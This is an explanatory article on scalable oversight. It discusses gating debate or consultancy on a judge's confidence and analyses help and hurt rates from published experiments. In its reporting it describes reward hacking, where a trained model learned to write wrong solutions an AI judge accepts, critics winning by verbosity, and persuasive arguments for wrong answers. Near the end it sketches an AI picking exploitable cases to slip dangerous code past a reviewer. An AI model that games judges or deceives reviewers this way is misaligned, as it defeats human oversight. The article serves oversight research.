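# Calling on debate or consultancy only when the judge is unsure

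## How a judge, a protocol and a confidence gate fit together

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems that know more or reason better than their supervisors. The supervisor, or judge, may be a person or a weaker AI model. The judge gives a verdict on a question, or on an AI's answer to it, either alone or after hearing AI systems argue under a fixed procedure called a protocol. Researchers have mostly studied two protocols: debate, in which two AIs argue for opposite answers, and consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer.

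Arguments can show a judge something they had missed, but can also persuade the judge to abandon a correct answer. One proposal for keeping most of the benefit while avoiding most of the harm is to have the judge answer first and state a confidence, then call in the debaters only if that confidence is low. This rule is called a confidence gate. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that tests a confidence gate and a judged debate together, so the evidence comes from experiments on the separate parts, plus some arithmetic.

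### Why a weaker judge may need help

Developers shape current models largely through feedback. A person or another model rates the outputs, and training makes highly rated outputs more likely. This works only if the rater can tell good outputs from bad ones. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, training produces a model that sounds truthful, whether or not it is.

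AI judges have the same weakness, which Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) measured in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback). They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge, and used the answer key only to track correctness. The set-up imitates a company that grades its new model with its previous one. When the judge saw only the solution, the model's reward kept rising while the share of correct solutions fell. The model had learned to write solutions that the judge would wrongly accept, which researchers call reward hacking.

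The same model then played a second role, writing a critique of each solution for the judge to read. The judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 74.7%, against 72.6% without the critic. That difference is small. It is more useful that accuracy stayed near its peak as training went on, because without an answer key nobody would know when to stop training. But the critic needed a word limit. In early runs without one, it won on almost every problem by writing long critiques, which the judge favoured.

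### Direct answering, consultancy and debate

One example of a question with two options is which summit lies farther from the centre of the Earth, Everest or Chimborazo in Ecuador. The right answer is Chimborazo. Everest is about 2.6 km higher above sea level, but the Earth bulges at the equator, so sea level near Chimborazo is about 4.7 km farther from the centre than it is near Everest.

In direct answering, the judge reads the question and picks an option, with no AI arguments. A judge who remembers that Everest is the world's highest mountain will probably pick Everest. Direct answering uses few resources and is the baseline that a protocol has to beat.

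In consultancy, one AI, the consultant, defends an answer and the judge can question it. Experimenters usually assign the consultant the right answer half the time and the wrong one the other half. A consultant defending Everest can accurately cite both mountains' heights above sea level and leave out the bulge, which makes the judge surer of a wrong answer. A consultant defending Chimborazo explains the bulge, and the judge probably switches. Michael and colleagues introduced this baseline as a worst case of training on human feedback, using the random assignment to represent an expert nobody can trust. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that everyday chatbot use is similar, since one model offers an answer and a person decides whether to accept it.

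The coin flip is artificial, because a model that knows the answer would normally argue for it. In open consultancy the consultant chooses which answer to defend, and a capable model asked about the mountains would most likely choose Chimborazo. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (LLMs are large language models), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) found that their consultant chose correctly on 84% of questions where the judge could see everything the consultant could. On the other 16%, the judge hears a fluent case for a wrong answer and nobody objects. The judges in that study were about as convinced by the consultant when it was wrong as when it was right. A better consultant doesn't necessarily fix this. *Confirmation bias* (2025) recounts an earlier experiment, with assigned answers, in which judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less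 accurate as a result.

In debate, two AIs defend opposite answers before the judge, typically for about three rounds, and each can object to the other's case. The debater for Everest cites the heights. The debater for Chimborazo brings up the bulge, and the debater for Everest has to argue that it is too small to matter. The debater for Chimborazo can then reply that the bulge gives Chimborazo 4.7 km, more than the 2.6 km height gap. The judge only has to compare two numbers and doesn't need to know any geodesy. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018, hoping, roughly, that telling a convincing lie is harder than exposing one.

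A judge can still pick the wrong side after a debater has exposed the flaw in the other's argument. Kenton and colleagues read twelve debates on synthetic logic puzzles that their strongest judge had decided wrongly. In eleven, the judge had made a logical error of its own, and often the losing debater had correctly pointed out the flaw in the winner's argument.

Some experiments assign roles less strictly. In open debate, one debater chooses its answer and the other must oppose it. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model proposes its own solution and a critic is free to agree with it. In all of these versions, a judge that takes no part in the argument gives the verdict.

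### The other thing that researchers call debate

The AI literature also uses "debate" for a different procedure, multi-agent debate, in which several models exchange answers, revise them after reading each other's, and settle on a joint answer, sometimes by majority vote. No weaker supervisor oversees them, and no model has to defend a losing side. This procedure is meant to improve the models' answers, whereas debate before a judge is meant to help the judge check the models.

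In *From Soliloquy to Agora* (2026), two teams of models turn optimization problems written in words into mathematical programs, then discuss their solutions until they reach a final one. On one benchmark, the joint solutions were right 70.0% of the time, against 63.0% for the better team on its own. When a separate model instead picked between the two teams' finished solutions, accuracy was 52.0% or 59.0%, depending on which model picked. The picker saw no debate about the solutions, so these results are weak evidence for or against judged debate.

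A confidence gate can be placed before either multi-agent debate or debate before a judge, but confusing the two would do damage here because they turn right answers wrong in different ways. In multi-agent debate, capable models change their own minds, while in debate before a judge, a weaker judge believes the wrong advocate. There's no particular reason to expect these failures to be equally common or to affect the same questions.

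### The mixed record of debate against direct answering

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the broadest early comparison in July 2024, using models several generations behind today's. They built two-option questions from nine tasks and sampled 128 questions from each. Gemini 1.5 Pro made the arguments. The judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro and three weaker models: Gemini 1.0 Pro, GPT-3.5 and the small open model Gemma 7B.

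Three of the nine tasks hid something from the judge. The debaters could read a source text and the judge could not, except for passages the debaters chose to quote. Here debate beat direct answering for every judge but Gemma 7B. (Letting the judge read the text worked better still, so debate was a partial substitute for the missing text.)

On five tasks in mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge, the judge saw everything the debaters saw, and the advantage mostly disappeared. GPT-3.5 did better with debate, Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro did better without it, and the difference for Gemini 1.0 Pro was not statistically significant. Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging debaters no stronger than itself. On the ninth task, which combined text and images, there was no significant difference. The authors suspected that the judges struggled partly because developers tune models to answer questions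 and rarely to judge arguments.

The split matters for gating because a judge who can't see the source text is close to guessing when answering directly. In the human debates that Michael and colleagues ran on stories the judge had not read, the judge's starting credence was between 45% and 55% in 91% of debates. A gate would have made little difference there, because it would have sent practically every question to debate. Gating can help only when the judge can answer some of the questions unaided, and in 2024 debate had the weaker record in that setting.

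Later results remain mixed. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), people judged factual claims about COVID-19 before and after hearing from GPT-4o. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. The debaters had reference sources to cite, so some of the gain may again come from access to information.

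Elasky and colleagues removed that advantage by using programming and logic problems that the judge could see in full, and compared debate with open consultancy. Debate clearly helped the judge in three of five model pairings, but brought no clear gain in the other two. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the pairings where debate didn't help, judges checked less for themselves once they had a critic to read. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings is a small number to base a rule on.

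*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that debate helped weak judges substantially, but less than two other protocols did. The study used only expert-level questions on which two strong models disagreed and one of them was right. Judges answered 19.6% of these correctly unaided, 49.2% after debate, 57.0% when the two models each made a case without answering the other, and 62.1% when the models could concede and look for the source of their disagreement. Because the study included only hard questions, it can't show how debate would affect a judge's answers to easy ones.

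### Help rate and hurt rate

Comparing a judge's accuracy before and after debate shows only the net effect of two kinds of change that partly cancel. The help rate is the share of all cases in which a protocol turns a wrong verdict right, and the hurt rate is the share in which it turns a right verdict wrong. Accuracy afterwards equals accuracy before, plus the help rate, minus the hurt rate.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) measured both flows in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Their judges chose between two statements about a scientific or technological development, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, heard Claude Opus 4.5 argue under one of the two protocols, and then chose again. The judges in the table are human participants and Claude Sonnet 4, an older model than Opus 4.5.

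| Judge and protocol | Right before | Help rate | Hurt rate | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans, debate | 41.3% | 20.7% | 4.3% | 57.6% |
| Humans, consultancy | 51.3% | 20.0% | 22.5% | 48.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 2.6% | 8.9% | 78.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, consultancy | 84.4% | 3.7% | 11.5% | 76.6% |

Consultancy barely changed the human judges' overall accuracy, but more than four in ten of them changed their verdict, about as often from right to wrong as from wrong to right. Claude Sonnet 4 started out right far more often than the humans did, so it had fewer errors to correct and more correct verdicts to lose. Its accuracy fell, though for debate the drop just missed statistical significance. A judge that starts with high accuracy can still improve, as GPT-5.2 did in the same experiment, going from 84.8% to 90.4% with debate. A lower starting accuracy doesn't guarantee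 a gain either, since the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

Rahman and colleagues count the flows differently, reporting what share of the initially right answers went wrong and what share of the initially wrong answers came right. Among judges who began with high confidence, debate overturned 13.1% of the right answers and repaired 33.3% of the wrong ones. Whether this improves accuracy overall depends on how many answers of each kind there are. If the two percentages stayed fixed, a judge who is right 60% of the time alone would have a help rate of about 13% and a hurt rate of about 8%, and would become more accurate. A judge who is right 90% of the time alone would have a help rate of about 3% and a hurt rate of about 12%, and would become less accurate. Debate would be equally persuasive in both cases. The basic reason for wanting a gate is that on easy questions there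 are few wrong answers to repair and many right ones to spoil.

### The gate, step by step

The procedure is short.

1. The judge answers the question directly and states a confidence.
2. The gate compares that confidence with a threshold that someone has fixed in advance, say 80%.
3. If the confidence reaches the threshold, the direct answer stands and no debate takes place.
4. If it falls short, the protocol runs and the judge, having heard the arguments, decides again. The new verdict is final.

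Suppose a judge is asked whether Everest or Chimborazo has the summit farthest from Earth's center. A judge who picks Everest with 65% confidence falls below the threshold, hears the debate, and has a good chance of switching to Chimborazo, the correct answer. If the judge picks Everest with 95% confidence, the gate skips the debate and lets the error through, because the judge never hears that Earth's equatorial bulge puts Chimborazo's summit farther out. The gate also skips the debate when a confident judge is right. A judge asked whether Paris or Lyon is the capital of France would pick Paris with near certainty, so no debater would get the chance to make a persuasive case for Lyon.

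The confidence might be a number that the judge states or one that an experimenter computes from a model's output. The gate is useful only if the judge is more likely to be right when confidence is higher. Raising the threshold sends more questions to debate, whether or not they need it, while lowering it saves money but leaves more of the judge's mistakes in place.

The experiment by Carro and colleagues includes all of these steps except the threshold. Each judge answers, states a confidence, hears the debate regardless of that confidence, and answers again. When Carro and colleagues divided the human judges by starting confidence, the less confident group gained roughly four percentage points more from debate. A gate depends on a difference in that direction, but this one was not statistically significant.

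Michael and colleagues had earlier used something like a confidence gate within the debate itself, to decide when to end a debate rather than whether to start one. After each round the judge stated a probability for each answer and chose whether to stop or hear another round. The judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability placed on the right answer, minus 0.05 for every extra round. Under this rule, a well-calibrated judge (one whose stated probabilities match how often they turn out right) should stop once about 99.4% sure, because even a round that settled the question completely would raise the expected score by only about as much as the penalty. Most rounds settle less than that, so the judge should often stop at a lower confidence.

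### A worked example

Suppose a judge faces 1,000 questions, 700 easy and 300 hard. On easy questions the judge is right 95% of the time alone and 90% of the time after debate. On hard questions the figures are 55% and 70%. These numbers are invented, but a 15-point gain and a 5-point loss are both consistent with the experiments above.

If the judge answers every question directly, it gets 665 easy and 165 hard questions right. Debating every question gives 630 and 210, only ten more in total. The obvious improvement is to debate only the hard questions, but the judge isn't told which ones are hard, so a real gate will separate them imperfectly. Suppose it sends 80% of the hard questions (240) and 20% of the easy ones (140) to debate.

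| Policy | Debates | Easy right | Hard right | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | 0 | 665 | 165 | 830 |
| Debate on everything | 1,000 | 630 | 210 | 840 |
| Gate sending 80% of hard, 20% of easy | 380 | 658 | 201 | 859 |
| Perfect routing by difficulty | 300 | 665 | 210 | 875 |

The gate beats debating everything by 19 questions, with 38% of the debates.

The general form takes one line. Let *s* be the share of hard questions that the gate sends to debate, and *f* the share of easy ones. Each hard question sent is worth 0.15 of a right answer on average, and there are 300*s* of them. Each easy question sent costs 0.05 of a right answer, and there are 700*f* of those. So the gain over direct answering is

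300 × 0.15 × *s* − 700 × 0.05 × *f* = 45*s* − 35*f*.

With *s* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.2 this comes to 36 − 7 = 29, and 830 + 29 = 859.

A gate can easily beat direct answering in this example. Even one that chose questions at random, so that *s* equaled *f*, would gain a little, because debating every question is slightly better than debating none. With 380 debates chosen at random the gain is about 4, so roughly 25 of the gate's 29 extra right answers come from targeting the hard questions. To beat debate on everything, the gate needs 45*s* − 35*f* to exceed 10. A gate that sends 80% of the hard questions to debate does so even if it also sends 70% of the easy ones. A gate that sends only 30% of the hard questions does worse than debate on everything once it sends more than 10% of the easy ones, though it would still run far fewer debates.

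The coefficients depend on the mix of questions as much as on the quality of the debate. With 900 easy questions and 100 hard ones, and everything else the same, the gain becomes 15*s* − 45*f*, and the gate that produced 29 extra right answers now produces 3. Someone who tunes a gate on a difficult benchmark could therefore see a much smaller gain on ordinary traffic.

A gate could in principle do better than perfect routing by difficulty, because debate hurts the judge on some hard questions and helps on some easy ones. Suppose that debate repairs 60% of the judge's wrong answers in both groups. To match the accuracies above, its help and hurt rates must then be 3% and 8% on easy questions, and 27% and 12% on hard ones. An oracle router, an imaginary gate that always takes whichever verdict is right, before or after the debate, would keep the 830 direct successes and add 21 easy and 81 hard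 repairs, for 932. No real gate can match it, but the gap between 932 and the 875 from perfect routing by difficulty comes entirely from differences between questions of the same difficulty.

The formula ignores those differences. It assumes that, within the easy group and within the hard group, the gate's choice is unrelated to whether the judge is right, alone or after debate. The 140 easy questions sent to debate would then be a representative sample of the 700, with the judge alone right on 133 and wrong on 7. But a real gate selects by confidence, and if the judge's confidence is at all related to its accuracy, its mistakes should be over-represented among the questions sent to debate. If the 140 included all 35 of the judge's mistakes on easy questions, debate with the same rates of repair and damage would fix 21 of them and spoil about 9 of the other 105 answers, for a net gain of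 12 correct answers instead of a net loss of 7.

Suppose instead that the 60 hard questions the gate keeps from debate are all ones the judge confidently got wrong. Debate would then fix 45 of the 75 mistakes that reach it and spoil 36 right answers, and the gain on hard questions would shrink from 36 to 9.

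## The claim that a protocol should never make easy judgments worse

Debate can make judgments on easy questions worse, and one response is to require that a protocol never do so. This requirement can mean three different things, and the strictest would rule out protocols worth having.

### Three versions of the claim

- The no-reversal rule: no judge who would have been right alone ends up wrong after hearing the arguments. The hurt rate is zero.
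- The easy-case rule: accuracy on easy questions doesn't fall. The protocol may spoil some right answers there if it repairs at least as many wrong ones.
- The overall rule: accuracy across all questions doesn't fall below direct answering. Gains on hard questions may pay for losses on easy ones.

Nobody seems to have proposed the no-reversal rule for debate, but research on decision support has a similar, looser rule. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) studies systems that require an expert to choose from a shortlist of possible labels. Shortlists raise accuracy on average, but when the right label is missing, an expert who would have picked it can't. The paper calls this counterfactual harm. Its method lets the user limit how often this harm may happen, rather than ban it, and looks for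 shortlists that stay within the limit. Using predictions from two studies with human subjects, the researchers found a trade-off between harm and accuracy. Zero harm looks more attainable in debate, perhaps because a debate never takes an option away from the judge.

The overall rule is the closest to something debate researchers have written. Kenton and colleagues write in their 2024 study that protocols would "ideally" improve on the judge's direct answers, which is a hope more than a requirement. The easy-case rule is the most natural reading of the claim, but no one seems to have advocated it in print.

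The claim also needs a definition of "easy". If easy questions are the ones this judge answered correctly alone, accuracy on them starts at 100% and can only fall, so the claim becomes a rule that the protocol must never reverse a correct judgment. Easiness has to be measured another way, such as by how often other judges get the question right or how confident this judge was beforehand.

Average accuracy can't show whether a protocol follows the no-reversal rule. Suppose one group of judges is right 84% of the time alone and a similar group is right 88% of the time after debate. The hurt rate could be anywhere from zero to 12%, reaching 12% if the second group would have been right alone on every question they got wrong. Asking the same judges before and after the debate gives a direct count of reversals, though judges who have already given an answer may be more reluctant to change it.

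### The argument from free information

The argument for some rule of this kind is that a judge can always ignore the transcript and do exactly as well as one who answers directly. Information that takes no effort to get can't hurt someone who uses it sensibly. On this view, if accuracy falls after a debate, the judge or the protocol must be at fault.

The step about free information has a proof behind it. The statistician I. J. Good published one in 1967 in a three-page note called "On the Principle of Total Evidence". Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, restates it and traces forerunners to Frank Ramsey and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson. For a judge who cares only about being right, the proof comes down to one inequality. Let *f*(*j*, *k*) be the judge's probability that verdict *j* is right and the transcript turns out in way *k*. Then

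Σ*ₖ* max*ⱼ* *f*(*j*, *k*) ≥ max*ⱼ* Σ*ₖ* *f*(*j*, *k*).

The left side is the judge's expected accuracy when reading first and choosing the best verdict for each possible transcript. The right side is the expected accuracy of choosing one verdict without reading. Reading can't lower expected accuracy, because the judge can still choose that one verdict whatever the transcript contains.

Suppose a judge has to decide whether computer programs are correct, and is 90% sure that each one is correct before hearing from a critic. The critic reports an apparent bug in 60% of faulty programs and 5% of correct ones. Out of 1,000 programs, it reports bugs in 60 of the 100 faulty ones and 45 of the 900 correct ones. A program with a reported bug is therefore more likely to be faulty than not, so the judge should reject all 105. The judge is then right 915 times, compared with 900 if it had accepted every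 program.

But this judge also changed 45 right verdicts to wrong ones, despite reasoning correctly. An ideal reasoner therefore breaks the no-reversal rule, and could follow it only by giving up the 60 corrections. The free-information argument supports rules about averages, but not a ban on individual reversals.

The claim that a protocol should never make easy judgments worse has support if "easy" means that the judge is confident beforehand. Suppose the judge is 99% sure that each program is correct. Of 1,000 programs, 990 are correct, and the critic reports a bug in about 50 of those and in 6 of the 10 faulty ones. Any given report is probably a false alarm, so the judge still accepts every program and does no worse than it would without the critic. At these rates, no report should change the verdict when the judge's confidence is above about 92%. An ideal judge would disregard the reports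 in such cases without being told to, so a rule that calls the critic only when the judge is unsure would only save it some reading.

All of this depends on the judge knowing how often the critic raises false alarms. Suppose the critic searches harder for plausible complaints and finds them in 20% of correct programs, or 180 of the 900. A judge who is 90% sure and knows about the 20% will ignore the critic and still be right about 900 programs. A judge who still believes the figure is 5% will reject 240 programs and be right about only 780. Good's theorem doesn't rule out this loss, because it concerns the accuracy the judge expects, which in this case is 915 correct judgments.

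Debaters who argue to win put a judge in much the same position. If an AI could have argued equally well for the other side, its strong argument is weak evidence. Mild selection for persuasiveness may be harmless, since accuracy barely changed when Kenton and colleagues let debaters submit the most persuasive of four drafts, but training a debater to win selects for it much more strongly.

### Can a judge ignore a bad argument?

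The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz points out that the free-information argument also assumes your future self will revise beliefs and make choices by the standard Bayesian rules. Even when that assumption holds, there are counterexamples. For instance, learning who the villain is would spoil a crime novel you want to read. Drawbacks of that kind hardly matter to a judge who only wants the right verdict. But the assumption about the future self matters a great deal, because the judge has to decide whether to disregard a persuasive transcript after reading it.

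Rahman and colleagues have the most direct evidence on whether people can do this. They screened 650 people to find 68 judges, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Each session lasted three rounds, and the judges could question the AI. After filtering, 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions remained.

In 140 of the consultancy sessions, the judge began with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one. These judges could have stayed right by ignoring the consultant, but only 49.3% were still right at the end. In the 83 sessions where the judge began with the wrong answer and the consultant argued for the right one, 74.7% of judges switched to the right answer, so consultants were more persuasive when they argued for the truth.

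In another 135 sessions of the same experiment, the judge began with the right answer and the consultant argued for it, but 10.4% of those judges still finished wrong. Perhaps they distrusted the consultant, or perhaps they had been close to guessing and guessed differently the second time. Some reversals after a debate, then, probably have little to do with how persuasive the debaters were. An experimenter could estimate how many by asking judges the same question twice with no arguments in between. Without that comparison, the no-reversal rule might reject a protocol that had no effect on judges' answers.

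Judges with mainstream views were less likely to abandon a right answer when the model faced an opponent. They switched from right to wrong in 22.9% of consultancy sessions and 8.6% of debate sessions. Their accuracy fell from 63.4% to 55.9% with consultancy and rose from 64.2% to 71.1% with debate. Sceptical judges improved with both protocols, from 59.3% to 64.3% with consultancy and from 62.0% to 69.0% with debate. The drop among mainstream judges is at least partly due to consultancy, since similar judges facing the same model did better when an opponent argued against it.

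AI judges have their own difficulty ignoring a transcript. In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, some judges checked less for themselves once they had a critic to read, and treated the critic's opinion as testimony to summarise. To ignore the transcript, such a judge would have to do the checking it had skipped, and it's unclear what would prompt it to.

### How many right answers debate spoiled

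Carro and colleagues provide the best test of whether a drop in accuracy comes from the judge or the protocol, because they showed many judges debates by the same model on the same set of questions. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, ten on each of ten subjects such as mirror life and quantum computers. In one pair, about American policy on supersonic airliners in the 1970s, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, and the false one is that it funded exploratory research and then lost interest. Each debate ran for three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn. No domain expert checked the statements, which is a weakness.

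The study split its 507 human participants across five experiments. The 16-point rise in accuracy with debate comes from 92 people, and the consultancy result comes from 80. The 92 also started with unusually low accuracy, below the 50% expected by chance. Two other groups read debates in the same way before discussing them, and their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% and from 50.5% to 54.3%. Neither rise was significant after correction for multiple tests. The average gain across the three groups is about ten points, which is probably a better estimate of debate's effect than 16.

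Converting the published percentages into counts shows what happened to the right and wrong answers separately.

| Judge and protocol | Accuracy | Right before | Of these, spoiled | Wrong before | Of these, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans, debate | 41.3% → 57.6% | 38 | 4 (10.5%) | 54 | 19 (35.2%) |
| Humans, consultancy | 51.3% → 48.8% | 41 | 18 (43.9%) | 39 | 16 (41.0%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% → 78.9% | 162 | 17 (10.5%) | 28 | 5 (17.9%) |
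| Claude Sonnet 4, consultancy | 84.4% → 76.6% | 162 | 22 (13.6%) | 30 | 7 (23.3%) |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.8% → 90.4% | 168 | 2 (1.2%) | 30 | 13 (43.3%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash, debate | 92.9% → 96.0% | 184 | 0 | 14 | 6 (42.9%) |

Debate turned about one in ten right answers wrong for both the humans and Claude Sonnet 4, though the match is partly luck because the human figure comes from only four people. Sonnet corrected a smaller share of its errors than the humans did, but even at their rate it would have corrected only about 10, fewer than the 17 right answers it lost. It would have had to correct 61% of its errors to break even. Its loss with consultancy was statistically significant, unlike its loss with debate.

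GPT-5.2 started from almost the same accuracy as Sonnet and improved significantly. The protocol and the debaters were the same, so the judge must account for most of the difference. Gemini 3 Flash didn't reverse any of its 184 right answers, so it met even the no-reversal rule in this sample. That is encouraging, but the result is still compatible with a true reversal rate of one or two in a hundred, and Gemini's gain wasn't significant.

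Gemma-3-4B's accuracy as a judge fell by about 25 points after debate, and most of the drop was due to the judge rather than the debaters. It was right 67.7% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 27.3% of the time when that argument came second, so it was favoring the first argument instead of weighing both. A system could guard against this by showing the judge both orders and keeping the direct verdict whenever the two results disagree.

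Some judges also became more wrong in a way that argument order doesn't explain. Carro and colleagues gave models a true or a false general belief about the subject before asking about specific statements. After debate, GPT-5.2's score rose from 86.4% to 99.5% with the true belief and fell from 16.7% to 5.6% with the false one. A good reasoner with a mistaken belief should usually move toward the truth after hearing both sides. They caution that the models may just have been following instructions, since the prompt told them to answer from the assigned point of view but to revise it if the arguments were strong enough.

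So the last step of the free-information argument holds up fairly well. When accuracy drops by more than chance would explain, something is usually wrong with the judge or the protocol, and it's worth finding out what. But every available judge has faults, and a protocol can still be worth using with a faulty judge if it's used on the right questions.

### What a strict rule can cost

Suppose 70% of questions are easy and 30% are hard. Protocol P leaves accuracy unchanged on easy questions and raises it by 5 percentage points on hard ones. Protocol Q lowers accuracy by 3 points on easy questions and raises it by 15 on hard ones. The easy-case rule allows P but not Q.

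Used on every question, P raises overall accuracy by 0.30 × 5 = 1.5 points. Q raises it by 0.30 × 15 − 0.70 × 3 = 2.4 points, because its gain on hard questions outweighs its loss on easy ones. With a perfect gate, which sends only the hard questions to the protocol, Q gains the full 4.5 points and P still gains 1.5. A rule against making easy judgments worse would therefore exclude Q, even though Q is more accurate overall in both cases and the gate would prevent its losses on easy questions.

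The table adds a workload with fewer hard questions. It also adds the imperfect gate from the earlier worked example, which sends 80% of hard questions and 20% of easy ones to the protocol. As before, the questions sent are assumed to be typical of their group. Figures are percentage-point gains over direct answering.

| Workload | P on everything | Q on everything | P, imperfect gate | Q, imperfect gate | Q, perfect gate |
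|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% easy, 30% hard | 1.5 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 3.2 | 4.5 |
| 90% easy, 10% hard | 0.5 | −1.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.5 |

When only a tenth of the questions are hard, using Q on every question is worse than using no protocol, but Q behind the imperfect gate still beats P. If fewer than about 5% of the questions are hard, Q loses accuracy even behind that gate.

This suggests applying the requirement to the whole system, including the gate that decides when to use the protocol. Someone relying on the verdicts cares whether the system does worse than the judge alone, and a protocol that damages easy judgments does no harm if the gate never uses it on easy questions. Requiring every component to be harmless by itself rules out combinations that work.

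The stricter approach still has some merit, because P's guarantee holds for any workload and any gate, even one that has stopped working. Q is safe only while the gate keeps most easy questions away from it and hard questions stay reasonably common. A developer who can't monitor either condition might sensibly prefer P and accept a smaller gain. Someone who adopts Q should at least measure its losses on easy questions, because those losses determine how good the gate has to be.

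### When a spoiled verdict costs more than a missed correction

Accuracy gives equal weight to spoiling a right answer and repairing a wrong one, though the two may not matter equally. If spoiling a right answer is *c* times as bad as repairing a wrong one is good, a protocol is worth using on a group of questions when its help rate on them exceeds *c* times its hurt rate. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, the human judges who heard debates had 19 repaired answers and 4 spoiled ones, so debate was worthwhile for them unless *c* was above 4.75. The no-reversal rule in effect makes *c* infinite, so no number of repairs can justify one spoiled answer.

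Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, argue that even in medicine it is a mistake to rank treatments by how many patients each would leave worse off. Their argument bears on the maxim "first, do no harm", which might seem to support a high value of *c*. In their imaginary tuberculosis example, at least half of patients would do better on strong antibiotics than on no treatment, and at least half would do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. Yet at least two thirds would do better on no treatment than on weak antibiotics. Comparing treatments two at a time by who is harmed can therefore lead doctors from no treatment to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones, which leave most patients worse off than no treatment. Sawant and Stensrud recommend comparing expected utility, which gives a consistent ranking.

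Their example needs outcomes with several grades, from death to full cure. When a verdict is simply right or wrong, the help rate minus the hurt rate equals the change in accuracy, so rankings by that difference can't be circular. But a cap on the hurt rate has a related problem, because harm can add up across revisions. If a developer revises a protocol three times and each revision gets wrong 3% of cases that the previous version got right, the final protocol could get wrong up to 9% of cases that the original got right. Each version should always be compared with the judge answering alone.

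Whether spoiling a correct verdict is especially harmful depends on what the verdict is used for. Elasky and colleagues point out that when a judge's verdicts train another model, accepting a wrong solution teaches the model that flawed reasoning is fine, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. A false acceptance therefore does more harm than a false rejection, and it does the same harm whether debate causes it or fails to correct it. In the three pairings where debate helped, it cut false acceptances by 7 to 10 percentage points compared with consultancy and left false rejections roughly unchanged, so the improvement was in the error that matters more for training.

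*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) argues that judge accuracy is the wrong measure for alignment. It proposes comparing an AI agent's score when it tells the truth with its score when it deceives. On that view, a small loss of accuracy on easy questions matters if it lets the agent score higher there by deceiving than by telling the truth, and may not matter much otherwise.

A high value of *c* is easier to defend when an AI can choose which cases to exploit. Carro and colleagues assigned their debaters a side on every question, so their hurt rates are averages over questions that nobody picked for being exploitable. An AI trying to get one dangerous piece of code past a reviewer needs to reverse only one judgment, and would look for a case where it expected to succeed. If the reviewer would have rejected that code without the protocol, then the protocol made the outcome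 worse, even if its average record is good.

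## Whether a judge's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones

A gate can keep a harmful protocol away from easy questions only if the judge's confidence before the debate separates right answers from wrong ones. How well it does so varies greatly with the judge, the task and the method of measuring confidence.

Most measurements so far come from experiments without debate, in which AI judges decided alone. They are still relevant because a gate uses the confidence the judge has before any debate starts.

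### Four ways to get a confidence

The easiest way to measure a judge's confidence is to ask for a number from 0 to 100 along with the verdict. This works for people and for any model that can write, but language models have a reputation for overstating their confidence and favoring a few round numbers.

The second way is to read the model's probabilities. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, so an experimenter can compare the probabilities of "A" and "B". Researchers used to recommend this over asking the model how confident it is. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, argues that this advice is out of date. In GPT models from the GPT-5 generation onward, stated confidence did better than probability-based scores on tasks where human raters disagree. The probabilities are also getting harder to obtain. Claude models have never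 returned them to outside users, and Google withdrew them with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The wording of the request also affects how closely a judge's confidence matches its accuracy. Hsiao warned judges that they had been overconfident in the past and told them to argue for both answers before choosing. Hsiao calls the second step self-debate, though one model does it within a single reply. On fact-checking tasks, these instructions cut the average gap between Claude Sonnet 4.5's confidence and its accuracy from 8.9 to 3.8 percentage points. Models from before 2025 lost accuracy under the same instructions.

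The third way is to ask the same question several times, with some randomness in the model's sampling, and count the verdicts. If eight of ten verdicts are "A", the confidence in A is 80%. This takes ten times as much compute as asking once, and it can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time.

The fourth way is to train a separate predictor on the model's internal activity. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) uses a linear probe, a simple regression that takes the judge's internal state at the end of its output and estimates the probability that the verdict is right. The probe adds little computation per verdict, but it requires access to the model's internals and a training set of verdicts already known to be right or wrong.

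### Calibration and discrimination

A judge's confidence scores can be assessed for calibration, which is how closely confidence matches accuracy, and for discrimination, which is how well the scores rank right verdicts above wrong ones. The terminology isn't settled. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026), for example, uses "calibration" to mean ranking.

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error. It sorts *n* verdicts into bins by confidence, often ten bins each a tenth wide, and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence:

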